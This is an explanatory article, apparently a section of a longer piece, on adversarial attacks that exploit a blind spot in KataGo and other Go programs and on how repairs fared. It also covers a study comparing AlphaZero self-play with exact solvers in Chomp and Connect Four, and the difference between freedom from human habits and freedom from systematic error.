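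The adversary was a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. It won against KataGo by steering games towards an unusual arrangement of stones in which KataGo wrongly judged a large group to be safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

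People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, whereas Shin received two from KataGo in 2026.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but people using the same idea also beat both programs, as well as FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate study in which a specially trained opponent beat a private copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy used no search and in 65% when the copy used 800 simulations per move.

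### How the repairs held up

Wang and colleagues had first found a simpler weakness, in which KataGo passed too early and lost under the scoring rules. They added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary trained against the repaired program exploited the more serious weakness described above.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on some games that started from positions of the kind the adversary exploited. These made up 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

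Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. The first of these two alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The last column gives the results when the repaired program used 65,536 simulations per move.

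| Repair | Won by earlier attackers | Won by an attacker trained against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen positions in KataGo's training | None by the original attacker | 56% (May 2024 network) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% by the original attacker, at 512 simulations | 78% |

Each new attacker exploited a variation of the same weakness, but the repairs made attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096.

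Repairs to KataGo also made the method harder for people to use. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one variation against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 simulations. With a later variation, he beat the same network at 4,096 simulations after only two failures. He also made a different kind of attack work when KataGo used a single simulation, but his attempts at 256 and 512 simulations failed.

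The transformer result shows that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because little pushes a program to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way. They do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

The repaired networks had practised on many examples and still failed on new variations, so missing positions can't fully explain the failures. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the networks evidently had not learned the general idea that connects them.

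The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's website indicates that the program's developers were still correcting blind spots in 2025. That December, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) listed ladders and adversarial attacks among the remaining imperfections of programs like AlphaZero.

In August 2026, KataGo's public training run began switching its self-play to transformers. The project's updates describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than the older ones but give no results against adversaries. The earlier transformer failed, so the change may not remove the weakness.

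### Would human games have helped?

A direct test would be to train two programs that differ only in whether they learn from human games, and then train attackers against both. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues did this.

The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect much protection. Wang and colleagues attacked a KataGo network from a continuation of the 2020 run, which had used human starting positions in its last 40 days. Those positions did not prevent the weakness, although they were a small part of the training and much more self-play followed.

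Tseng and colleagues also mention programs that learned from games played by people and by other programs. One of these, whose network combined convolution with a transformer, was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some of the dangerous positions. Because the two networks differed in design, it is impossible to tell whether the human games made it more robust.

Ordinary human games probably contain few such positions. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their study. If the positions were common in human play, someone would probably have noticed the weakness earlier.

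Online players also helped with the repairs by finding new versions of the problem, which KataGo's developers added to its training positions. They were useful because they looked for the program's mistakes, not because their games were models of good play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of programs might find more mistakes automatically, but their own version needed a lot of computation, with the attackers taking 18 times as much as the defenders.

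### Checking self-play against exact answers

Nobody knows the correct move in most Go positions, so researchers can usually find a program's mistakes only by beating it or analysing a position in depth. In small games, a computer can calculate the correct move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used two such games to test whether AlphaZero's method leads to perfect play.

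In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

The Chomp solver gives each position a Grundy number, g, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position the player can move to. If only the losing square remains, g is 0. With one other square, the player can take it and leave a position where g is 0, so g is 1. With one square to the right of the losing square and one below it, taking either leaves a position where g is 1, so g is 0. A player facing a position where g is 0 loses against perfect play. From any other position, the player can win by moving to one where g is 0.

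On a square board, the first player can do this by taking the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. AlphaZero does this in the sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. This simple strategy fails on a 9 × 10 board because the row and column would have different lengths.

For each rectangular board and for Connect Four, Kong and colleagues examined 60 self-play games from three training runs. They also tested the programs on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. The table shows how often the program chose a move the solver rated best. "With solver" means that the solver's best moves were an additional training target for the policy, while the search and the value target stayed the same.

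| Game | Full games, self-play alone | Full games, with solver | Random positions, self-play alone | Random positions, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

Self-play alone produced no perfect game in any row. On both Chomp boards, the first move was always wrong. In Connect Four, the program averaged 0.9 correct moves before its first mistake, and solver training raised this to 5.3. Giving the Chomp network the last three positions instead of one did not help.

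On the 10 × 11 board, the program trained with the solver played 60 perfect games but still chose wrongly in 6 of the 35 random positions. The solver labelled only positions from the program's self-play games. Once the program played well from the start, those games probably stopped reaching many other positions, so the solver could no longer label them.

One Connect Four game shows how mistakes can enter the training data. The program, playing first, could have forced a win by starting in the centre, but it chose the second column from the right, which loses against perfect play. The second player later made mistakes, and the first player won. In training, this result would label the position after the opening move as a loss for the second player, who could have forced a win from there.

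Misleading labels were common. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that were lost against perfect play, the player to move went on to win. But with solver training the figure rose to 17.4%, even though the program chose better moves, so misleading labels alone do not explain the difference in play.

The Connect Four percentages also overstate the errors somewhat, because the solver counts a slower winning move as a mistake, while AlphaZero gets the same reward for any win. Each run used only 7,000 training games in Chomp and 14,000 in Connect Four, compared with millions for the original AlphaZero. The study shows that self-play can settle into imperfect play in simple games, but it does not show that the errors would persist with much more training.

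### Two meanings of "less biased"

Someone who calls a self-taught program less biased may mean that it is free of human habits or of systematic error. An error is systematic if it stays in the same direction however much data the program collects.

Suppose Black has a winning move in a Go position, but the network gives it almost no probability. If Black loses 95 of every 100 self-play games from there, the value estimate settles near −0.90. Another 10,000 games played the same way would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the correct value of +1, because both players would keep making the same mistake, which does not average out as random blunders do.

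Starting from random weights prevents a program from copying human errors, but its own training can still produce errors. Correcting these doesn't always require human examples. KataGo's developers used human positions to improve its play in the flying dagger, but Kong and colleagues made the programs' moves more accurate by using a solver, which has no human habits.

KataGo and ELF OpenGo learned from separate sets of self-play games, yet both misjudged the same kind of position. Agreement between self-taught programs is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A method that does not learn from self-play, such as an exact solver, is a better check.
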